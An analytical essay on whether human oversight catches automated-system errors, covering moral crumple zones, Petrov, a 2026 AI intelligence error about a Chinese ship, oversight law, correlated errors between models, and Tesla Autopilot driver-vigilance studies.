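The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that demanding a responsible human can produce a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

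One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only that the system had sent the valve a command to close. The operators thought this meant the valve was closed, so they made the problem worse, and they received much of the blame. Drivers can end up in the same position, like the safety driver whom Arizona prosecutors charged after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

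The objection challenges the core of the answerability argument. A supervisor who had two seconds to correct an unpredictable machine deserves blame no more than the maker or operator in Matthias's account. Putting that supervisor in charge therefore leads the public to blame someone who does not deserve it.

Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that the person Elish describes doesn't have it. If the operators could not have understood the situation, tracing responsibility leads to the people who designed the panel, wrote the procedures or decided how to train the staff. On this view, a company that wants a driver to be responsible must give them enough information, time and authority to prevent the harm. If it can't, it must take responsibility itself or not sell the car.

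This is a good reply, but it makes the position depend on evidence about performance. Its defenders can still hold that a person should decide even when the machine is more accurate. But they need to know *d*, the chance that the supervisor recognises an error, and *c*, the chance of correcting it in time. If either is close to zero, the supervisor isn't deciding anything in the sense that the defenders value, and is only a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for the machine's errors.

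Requiring a person to decide could also endanger a warship's crew, because the ship's defensive gun may have to fire at an incoming missile before anyone could judge the target. Most defenders of the principle would probably accept an officer's earlier decision to switch the gun on as the human decision. The dispute is then about how far in advance a person may decide.

### Petrov and the Chinese ship

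Supporters of this position usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack because he thought an American first strike would involve many more missiles, knew the satellite system was new, and had no confirmation of a launch from ground radar. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

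Both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions fit Petrov well. He responded to a reason outside the computer's analysis, the strangeness of a five-missile attack, and he understood the system's weaknesses. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) connects the ideal Petrov represents with a 2024 joint statement by the United States and China that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

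People admire Petrov because he was right. His story is evidence that a person can catch a machine's error, which is an argument about accuracy. It would support the claim that a person must decide whatever the error rate only if it were still persuasive had the missiles been real, or had officers in his position usually made things worse. It is also a single case, famous because it ended well. Petrov later doubted that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have done the same.

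The second case began in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed it on CNN on 18 September. An intelligence report had circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The claim was false. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays most of the details, which come from four unnamed sources:

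1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
2. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated.
3. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
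4. Officials took a closer look at the intelligence behind the report. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation.

According to a CNN passage in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), the officials made their check "only just before the planned operation". Keating points out that it is unclear what made them look or how they established the error. They may have followed a routine procedure, or someone may have had a lucky suspicion. The difference matters because a routine check would probably catch the next false report as well.

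People made every decision in this case. An analyst chose to circulate the finding, and commanders chose to prepare the boarding. If the troops had boarded the ship, the operation would still have satisfied a rule that a person must decide. The machine's error entered earlier, as evidence, and the familiar format made it look like ordinary intelligence work. Petrov knew he was judging a computer's output, but the officials learned that a chatbot was involved only from their late check, so at first they had no particular reason to look for the kind of mistake a chatbot makes.

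Meaningful human control better explains what went wrong. The operation was tracking a reason that did not exist, and the people in charge did not understand how the report had been produced. Labeling the analysis as AI-generated and linking to the original intelligence would have helped them understand this. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

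In other cases from recent wars, people approved a machine's suggestions without much scrutiny. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that, early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The Israeli military has disputed this account and said that its analysts check targets independently. If the report is accurate, the officers were in the loop, but their approval did little to protect the people whom the system had misidentified.

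The bombing of an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of that war shows how hard it is to find someone to answer for a death. The attack killed more than 150 people, mostly children, and many critics suspected AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead. Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause, and that US forces struck 1,000 targets that day with the help of Maven, a command system made by Palantir. Blaming "humans" does not close Matthias's gap unless it identifies particular people who could have known the data was outdated. With 1,000 targets struck in a day, responsibility may have been divided among so many people that none of them had all the relevant information.

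### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 contains its main rule on human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The supervisor must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
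- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

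The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, which include software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and largely leaves cars to vehicle-safety law. Article 14 will therefore directly govern medicine, but not driving or war.

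McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says how companies should comply. This is a little unfair, since Article 14 lists what the supervisor must be able to do. But it requires only the conditions for effective oversight, not the kind of experimental evidence that Green wants before deployment. Providers must test their systems and document an assessment of the oversight measures they need, but they do not have to measure what share of the machine's errors a supervisor catches or how many correct decisions the supervisor wrongly overrides. A hospital could therefore have a well-designed display, a trained clinician and a working stop button, and still not know whether patients were safer.

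In the United States, the main text on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define what is appropriate or require a person in the loop. A commander's judgement about where, when and against what to use a weapon may be enough to meet this requirement.

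The directive comes closer than Article 14 to requiring evidence. Weapons must be tested realistically and have controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. At the second review, they must confirm that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgement. But the directive sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from the senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

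The directive would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, because it covers weapons and the analyst used a chatbot. The Pentagon has broader principles that require its AI to be traceable and its staff to exercise appropriate judgement. But according to Schuler's account of the CNN report, military organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. A person can therefore decide whether to use force based on AI-generated evidence that nobody had a clear duty to check.

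The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* describes a draft that relaxed the limits on solely automated decisions, as long as the people affected could make representations, ask for "meaningful human intervention" and challenge the result. Parliament passed the bill in 2025. Like the EU's right to contest a decision, these rights help a person only after the decision has been made.

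*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, asks for more than a human's mere presence. As Crick explains, the committee wants anyone who reviews an automated decision to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. These conditions would rule out rubber-stamping, but they concern the reviewer's situation rather than their results. An informed and independent radiologist can still miss most of a program's errors, and only measuring the radiologist's performance would reveal this.

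The committee also raises a concern like Elish's, but about companies. It finds that powerful AI developers can too freely pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot risks. It wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, and calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

None of this is law. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments in the two months it had to reply to the committee.

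## Does disagreement between machines reveal the dangerous errors?

The protection from a disagreement alarm depends first on *r*, the share of the machine's errors that reach the supervisor. If both systems make the same mistake, the alarm does not sound, and even an ideal supervisor cannot correct the error.

In Fridman and colleagues' test on photographs, 10.7% of all images would still have had the wrong label after a perfect reviewer had corrected every image on which the two networks disagreed. The networks agreed on 76.7% of the images, so the label they agreed on was wrong about one time in seven. These results imply a limit to the abstract's claim that disagreement is "sufficient to arbitrarily improve the accuracy" of a system if a person reviews the disputed cases. In driving, designers could lower the disagreement threshold until the person reviewed everything, but the person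 would then be doing the whole job.

### The errors that the two networks shared

The published error rates are enough to work out how often the networks failed together:

| ResNet-50 (primary) | VGG-16 (secondary) | Share of images | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 66.0% | No |
| Right | Wrong | 8.8% | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 5.0% | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different label | 9.5% | Yes |
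| Wrong | Wrong, with the same label | 10.7% | No |

ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were both wrong on the same 20.2% of the images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 7.3%, the product of their error rates (0.252 × 0.290). Their errors were correlated, meaning that they fell on the same images more often than chance would produce. When ResNet-50 was wrong, VGG-16 was also wrong about 80% of the time. Some overlap is unavoidable, since an ambiguous photograph is hard for any network.

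The alarm still caught 57.6% of ResNet-50's errors, but largely because there were 1,000 labels to choose from. In about two thirds of the errors it caught, both networks were wrong but chose different labels. That can't happen with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a head scan shows a bleed, because there is only one wrong answer. If the networks' errors had overlapped as much on such a question, the alarm would have caught only about 20% of ResNet-50's errors.

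Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that separates the two causes of shared errors. If the systems err at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the systems fail on exactly the same cases. For Fridman's two networks, it comes to about 0.65. For a yes-or-no question and two equally accurate systems with error rate *e*, the formula gives a simple result:

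$$r = (1 - e)(1 - \rho)$$

When errors are rare, *r* is therefore close to 1 − *ρ*. With a correlation of 0.65, a disagreement alarm would catch about a third of the errors, no matter how attentive the supervisor was.

### What an imperfect reviewer does to the result

The published top-5 error of 2.8% assumed a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer gets a share *h* of the disputed images wrong, whether by missing an error or by spoiling a correct label, then

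$$\text{top-5 error} = 2.8\% + 23.3\% \times h$$

At *h* = 10%, the error rate is 5.1%, compared with 8.0% for ResNet-50 alone. Review makes the error rate worse if *h* is above about 22%, which is how often ResNet-50's five best guesses missed the right label on the disputed images. The reviewer therefore helps only by doing better than the machine on those images. Disputed images are probably harder than average for people too, so a hospital that estimated *h* from its radiologists' accuracy on ordinary scans could underestimate it.

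### How often the alarm would be right on the road

The driving alarm's 90.4% accuracy came from a test with equal numbers of disengagement and ordinary windows. But the 6,500 six-second disengagement periods make up only about 2.6% of the 420 hours of recorded Autopilot driving.

Suppose that the alarm misses 9.6% of disengagement windows and sounds in 9.6% of ordinary ones. The share of alarm windows that belong to a disengagement is then

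$$\frac{0.904 \times 0.026}{0.904 \times 0.026 + 0.096 \times 0.974} \approx 0.20$$

Only about one alarm window in five is genuine. Nearly one second in ten of ordinary driving raises an alarm, which adds up to more than five minutes of false alarms in every hour. The driver might get a few long warnings or hundreds of short ones, depending on how the disagreements cluster.

This calculation assumes that the two error rates are equal and that all the disengagements happened within the 420 hours. If the alarm missed 14% of disengagement windows and sounded in 5% of ordinary ones, about three in ten alarm windows would be genuine. If some of the disengagements happened outside those hours, their rate would be below 2.6% and the alarm would be right less often.

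The figures also imply about one disengagement every four minutes, so most of them can hardly have been dangerous. If one in ten was (an invented figure), and the alarm caught those as often as the rest, only about one alarm second in 50 would concern a danger. Dangerous errors can also go uncounted, because a disengagement is by definition a moment when the driver or the car noticed a reason to change control. Neither did in San Antonio, so that crash would not have counted as a disengagement. We can therefore learn little from the 90.4% figure about the errors that neither the driver nor the car noticed, which are the ones a supervisor most needs an alarm for.

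### Programs that different people wrote

Engineers used disagreement alarms long before neural networks. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned the signals red when two programs gave different results. Both designs had a safe fallback, so nobody had to work out which program was right. But they depended on the two programs seldom making the same mistake.

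*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

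The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced (about 126, inferred from the paper's test statistic). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at both universities made these shared mistakes. In one example, students checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If testing does this, failures could become more correlated as systems improve.

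Comparing outputs would probably catch more errors than the experiment suggests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different outputs. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the application they had studied, but they advised against relying on the method where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

Later evidence is mixed. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% were positively correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have found them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Whether programs fail independently may therefore depend on how well engineers write the specification and test each program.

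*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 passed the entry tests. These programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

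Combining programs by majority vote still helped, as groups of three averaged 131 failures per million tests, compared with 387 for individual programs. But a single program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the individual average would have been about 173. So the vote was very good at removing errors peculiar to one program but much less effective against errors that many programs shared. Even the worst groups of three failed on only 419 tests, compared with 10,469 for the worst program.

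### Neural networks and language models

Two neural networks can make the same errors because they learned from the same examples. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested this in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* with small networks that recognised handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs. Networks trained on the same images had error correlations of 0.71–0.74. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to 0.57–0.66, while using a different architecture barely changed them.

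They asked whether companies could prove a self-driving car safe by testing its parts separately, as in the voting scheme Mobileye's researchers proposed. That scheme includes a factor *c* for how much more often two subsystems fail together than independent ones would. If each subsystem misses an object with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, *c* is about 1 + *ρ*/*p*. For subsystems that each miss one object in 10,000, even a correlation of 0.01 makes *c* about 100. A correlation of 0.25 makes it about 2,500, which raises the upper bound on the vote's miss rate from three in 100 million, the figure for independent subsystems, to 75 in a million. A single subsystem misses 100 in a million, so the vote would guarantee little improvement.

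Those correlations come from toy networks that were wrong on roughly 10% to 30% of cases. It is unclear whether a production system that errs once in 10,000 cases would have the same correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues also found that proving the correlation negligible takes about as much data as testing the whole car directly, so a company cannot just assume it is negligible.

Language models are a useful further test because researchers can compare hundreds of them on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This fits Knight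 and Leveson's suggestion that the mistakes that remain as systems improve are the ones they share.

Agreement was even greater on a benchmark of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

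A lone dissenter on such a panel is outvoted but can still trigger an alarm. The results in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) can be used to estimate how often such an alarm would sound and how many errors it would miss. Nine models judged 1,000 items on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The majority of the models was wrong on 280 items. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them.

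An alarm that sounded whenever any of the nine dissented would therefore have caught 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%, but it would also have sent the reviewer about 430 of the 720 correct answers. In the supervision formula, *r* is 0.90 and *q*, the share of correct decisions that the person reviews, is 0.60. Fridman's two image networks had an *r* of 0.58 and a *q* of 0.12. Adding more systems can expose more errors, but here the reviewer would have had to check about two thirds of all items.

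Even in a larger panel, all the models can be wrong on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models on 330 open-ended mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%, so measuring how often pairs of systems fail together may underestimate how often a whole panel does. Some of these errors would still trigger a disagreement alarm, because models can give different wrong answers to an open question.

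Gorbett and colleagues come closest to measuring *r* for a yes-or-no decision. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Disagreement exposed 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's errors, depending on how they read the verdicts. The claims concerned facts, texts and film reviews, so the figures may not apply to medical scans or driving. Still, they suggest that checking against a second model of the same general kind would miss more than half of the errors.

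### Making the second system more different

Defenders of arguing machines can reply that these tests mostly paired similar systems. A better design would pair systems that fail on different cases, and the measurements suggest which differences between systems matter. The last column of the table below applies the formula for *r* to rare errors on a yes-or-no question, assuming two equally accurate systems.

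| Pair of systems | Correlation of errors | Share of errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Image networks, same training images | 0.71–0.74 | 26–29% |
| Image networks, separate training images | 0.57–0.66 | 34–43% |
| Image networks, different views of one object | about 0.25 | about 75% |
| Language models, same family | 0.36 | 64% |
| Language models, different families | 0.26 | 74% |

Combining networks helped most when each had a different view. Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles. Each network alone was right about 75% of the time, and combining their answers raised accuracy to 89%. When five networks all saw the same flat image of a letter, combining their answers raised accuracy only from 91% to 92%. This supports the carmakers who pair a camera with radar or lidar, although five views of a computer-generated digit are weak evidence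 about three physical sensors in heavy rain.

Changing the model family lowered the correlation shown in the table, but Gorbett and colleagues found that this hardly changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one method of reading the models, the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often two models make the same error depends on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation, so a second model that is very different but less accurate may expose no more errors.

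For AI-written programs, using different models gave a clearer benefit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much voting improved reliability, as a percentage of the improvement possible if the programs' errors were independent. When different models wrote the programs, votes of three achieved 43% and votes of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote them all, voting achieved less than 30%.

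Engineers can also train networks to fail differently by penalising one network for repeating another's mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues found that a mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised a pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A heavy penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. An outsider who trains only the second network could in principle apply such a penalty if they had examples of the primary network's mistakes.

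### Other ways to decide when to call

An alarm can also respond to the machine's own confidence. The classic version is Chow's reject rule, which dates from research on character recognition in the 1950s. Let *P* be the probability that the machine's best answer is right, and let *k* be the cost of calling a person as a fraction of the cost of an error. The machine should call the person when

$$1 - P > k$$

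If calling a person is one twentieth as bad as an error, the machine should call whenever it assigns its answer less than a 95% probability of being right. No other rule does better if the probabilities are accurate and *k* includes the harm from the person's own mistakes. The rule needs no second system, but it depends on a trustworthy *P*, so a machine that assigns 99% to a wrong answer will not call.

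Confident errors may escape a disagreement alarm too. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain group and almost exactly 1 in the most certain group. There were presumably few errors in the most certain group, but the second network made nearly all the same ones as the first.

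When two systems agree, their confidence can still help reveal errors. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two models had both accepted and ranked them by the less certain model's confidence. In the best case, a false claim ranked as more suspicious than a true one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On new kinds of claims, their detection methods reached only 64% to 66%. The best way to find shared errors was to use a more accurate reader.

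They also tested a check that doesn't need the correct answers. They asked two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accepted both claims, they must have shared an error. This check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, when it used the models' written answers and adjusted for a tendency to say yes. It can't expose a mistake that both models make consistently.

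Another possible trigger is an ensemble, a group of copies of one network. In the driving simulator described earlier, ensembles caught every failure in extremely unfamiliar conditions. This seems to conflict with the high correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues found between networks with the same training data. The copies' outputs probably differ when a scene is unfamiliar but agree when the copies have learned the same error from their shared training.

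All these triggers estimate whether the machine is likely to be wrong, and ignore whether the person would do better. Learning to defer includes both. Engineers use past cases that record the correct answer and the person's own answer, and train a system to pass on a case when

$$P(\text{person right}) > P(\text{machine right})$$

Suppose the software is 70% likely to be right about a blurred scan, and radiologists are right about 60% of such scans (invented figures). A confidence rule might send the scan to a radiologist, whereas a system that had learned to defer would keep it. Chen cites research on chains of models, where passing on cases by confidence alone can likewise be a poor choice if it ignores the next model's errors. The weakness of learned deferral is that it depends on records. A hospital may have few examples of a rare and dangerous condition, and a radiologist at the end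 of a night shift may perform worse than the records suggest.

| Trigger | What it needs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a second system | The primary's inputs and outputs | Mistakes that both systems make |
| The machine's own confidence | An accurate confidence score, usually from the maker | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | The original design and training data | Mistakes that every copy has learned |
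| A claim and its opposite | The ability to put chosen questions to the machine | Consistent mistakes |
| Learned deferral | Past cases with correct answers and the person's decisions | Mistakes on cases unlike the records |

For an outsider who can't see inside a car's driving system, disagreement with a second system is often the only practical trigger for human review. A manufacturer with full access could combine several triggers, but each additional one would also send the supervisor more correct decisions.

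### Testing the alarm on accidents

Measuring how often two systems agree and are wrong in real accidents would settle the matter. Researchers could collect sensor recordings from crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on and failed to respond correctly. They would then run the second system on each recording and count how often the alarm sounded early enough for a driver to act. With 100 crashes, their estimate of *r* would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. Because every case would be a known failure, they would not need the billions of miles of driving it takes to observe rare failures.

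They would have to set the disagreement threshold beforehand, keep those crashes out of the second system's training data, and run the same alarm on ordinary driving to measure *q*. A hospital could run the same test on bleeds that its software missed and doctors later confirmed. The timing of the alarm would matter as much as detection. In San Antonio, a second system that recognised the stopped Honda only in the last second would have disagreed with the Ford's software too late to save anyone.

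## Do drivers notice and correct a car's mistakes?

Even when an alarm detects a car's error, the driver still has to recognise it (*d* in the formula for error after supervision) and correct it in time (*c*). Fridman's case for keeping the driver depends on both. By 2019 his group at MIT had filmed enough Tesla drivers to look for evidence of whether drivers do this.

### Every tricky situation handled in time

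In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and other MIT researchers filmed drivers and the road in Teslas that covered about 323,000 miles, 34.8% of them under Autopilot. They examined 18,928 moments at which Autopilot had disengaged and found 8,729 "tricky situations" around them, meaning scenes that could in theory have led to a crash. Several annotators reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they concluded that the driver had in every case.

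Drivers acted before a problem developed in 90.6% of situations and reacted quickly enough to a developing one in 4.5%, according to Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary posted on Slashdot. The summary classes the other 4.9% as "other". These percentages cover 8,682 situations, and MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot* (2019) attributes the remaining 47 corrections to the car.

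The researchers measured what they call functional vigilance, which includes noticing danger and judging when to let Autopilot drive and when to take over. Laboratory tests of vigilance usually don't let people choose when to watch, so a driver could do badly on such a test and still manage Autopilot sensibly.

No failures in 8,729 situations is a strong result for situations of that kind. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3/*n*:

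$$\frac{3}{8729} \approx 0.034\%$$

That is about one failure in 2,900 situations. But the study is far too small to measure the risk of death. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, and the drivers in the study drove about 112,500 miles using Autopilot. If Autopilot with a driver had been 100 times as deadly as ordinary driving, the study would most likely still have recorded no deaths. The researchers warned that their data could not show how safe the cars were overall.

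### Who took part, and which errors the study could find

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the favourable finding on Twitter without the warning. Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist and frequent critic of Tesla, responded in The Drive with *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. He objected mainly to how MIT chose the drivers. Short-term participants drove MIT's own cars after passing checks of their criminal and driving records, and received more training than most buyers do. Long-term participants drove their own Teslas, and MIT recruited them through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. Niedermeyer suspected that many of them were enthusiasts or shareholders who would drive carefully to make the product look good.

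Niedermeyer acknowledged that he might be biased because Fridman had blocked him on Twitter. He published without a reply from Fridman. He also credited the researchers with pointing out that the sample had no teenage drivers, that Tesla owners tended to be keen on technology, and that complacency might develop over a longer period than the study covered.

The cameras may have improved the drivers' behaviour too. An anonymous commenter on Rei's post who claimed to have taken part wrote that they remembered the cameras and paid extra attention perhaps 1% of the time. This is one person's recollection, and people are poor judges of how cameras affect them.

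Fridman gave a partial reply in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* episode, recorded soon after the paper came out. He said that Tesla had never funded his research and that he had never owned a Tesla or its stock. He described his sample as "just a small subset" of drivers and asked Musk whether the result would hold more widely. Musk thought the question would soon stop mattering, because he predicted that human intervention would make the car less safe by the end of 2020 at the latest. Tesla still requires drivers to supervise the software in 2026. Fridman disagreed with Musk about monitoring and expected driver-facing cameras to be useful in both the short and long term.

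As in the test of Fridman's alarm, the researchers examined only the moments around disengagements, so they would not have counted a drift over a lane line that the driver missed and Autopilot corrected. Even a perfectly representative group of drivers would not have fixed this. Their method would have caught a miss that ended in a late swerve, but the annotators found none. The study is good evidence that these drivers had few such narrow escapes, but it can't show what share of Autopilot's errors they noticed.

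The car's 47 corrections may be the only cases that entered the sample without a driver acting first. If so, they are the fairest test of whether drivers were ready. Even if drivers were ready all 47 times, by the same rule of thumb (3/47) they could be unprepared in up to about 6% of such cases.

### Where drivers look

Later work at MIT measured attention more directly. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) compared where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off on a highway, using 290 cases that did not involve an emergency.

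With Autopilot on, drivers looked at the road less, and glanced away from it for longer, than when they steered themselves. They also checked mirrors and other driving-related areas less often. Their most frequent and longest glances away were down or to the centre of the dashboard, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. They did not compensate by looking at the road for longer in between.

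This finding and the 2019 study's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Most of the tricky situations gave drivers plenty of warning, since a driver can see a construction zone or a difficult merge well before reaching it. Someone who looks away for two seconds will still handle it in time, but the same glance could be fatal if the car suddenly steered towards a barrier.

A simple model makes the difference clearer. Let *s* be the number of seconds a driver can lose before it is too late to react, *g* the length of a glance away from the road, and *λ* the number of such glances per second. If the hazard appears at a random moment, then

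$$P(\text{driver looks up too late}) = \lambda \, E[\max(g - s,\, 0)]$$

where *E* is the average over all glances. Only the part of a glance that exceeds *s* is dangerous.

Take an invented driver who, in each minute, looks away ten times for one second and once for five seconds. This driver's eyes are off the road for a quarter of the time:

| Seconds the driver can lose | Example | Chance of looking up too late |
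|---|---|---|
| 6 | Construction zone visible far ahead | 0% |
| 2 | The car in front changes lane and reveals a stopped one | 5% |
| 0 | The car steers abruptly towards a barrier | 25% |

The driver would handle every construction zone and still miss one in 20 of the stopped cars. If the stopped cars appeared once in 100,000 miles (also an invented figure), a study the size of MIT's would include about one of them and have about a 5% chance of recording a miss.

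Real drivers choose when to look away, and they probably do so less on difficult roads, which makes the model too pessimistic. But the model also assumes that a driver who looks at a hazard will react to it. In test-track experiments published in 2018, people supervised a very reliable automated car for half an hour before the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag in the lane. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with it. What a driver expects of the car may therefore matter as much for *d* as where the driver looks.

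### Why a better car may have a worse supervisor

According to Rei's summary, drivers in the 2019 study stayed vigilant because they learned Autopilot's weaknesses by using it and because they met tricky situations too often to trust it completely. The person who said they had taken part had learned, for example, that Autopilot worked poorly just after the top of a hill, and watched for stopped cars and motorway exits.

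The published figures support the second explanation. The drivers met a tricky situation at least once every 13 miles on average, or about every 11 minutes at 70 mph. Most of the decline in people's vigilance comes in the first 15 minutes of watching, so Autopilot interrupted drivers about often enough to keep them alert. The partially automated car that McWilliams and Ward mention needed its driver once in 150 to 250 miles, which is not often enough to keep a driver alert.

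Newer software also seems to fail less predictably. The testing firm AMCI drove Tesla's Full Self-Driving for more than 1,000 miles, and InsideEVs reported that the software could handle the same scenario dozens of times and then suddenly need the driver to take over. A driver can learn to take over before every hilltop, but can't anticipate a failure that follows no visible pattern. Most of the miles in the 2019 study came from older versions of Autopilot, so its result may not apply to cars running the newer software.

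Musk has said that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, and he blamed complacency. That fits the idea that vigilance declines with use, but experienced users also drive more miles with the system on, so they would have more of the accidents even if their attention never slipped.

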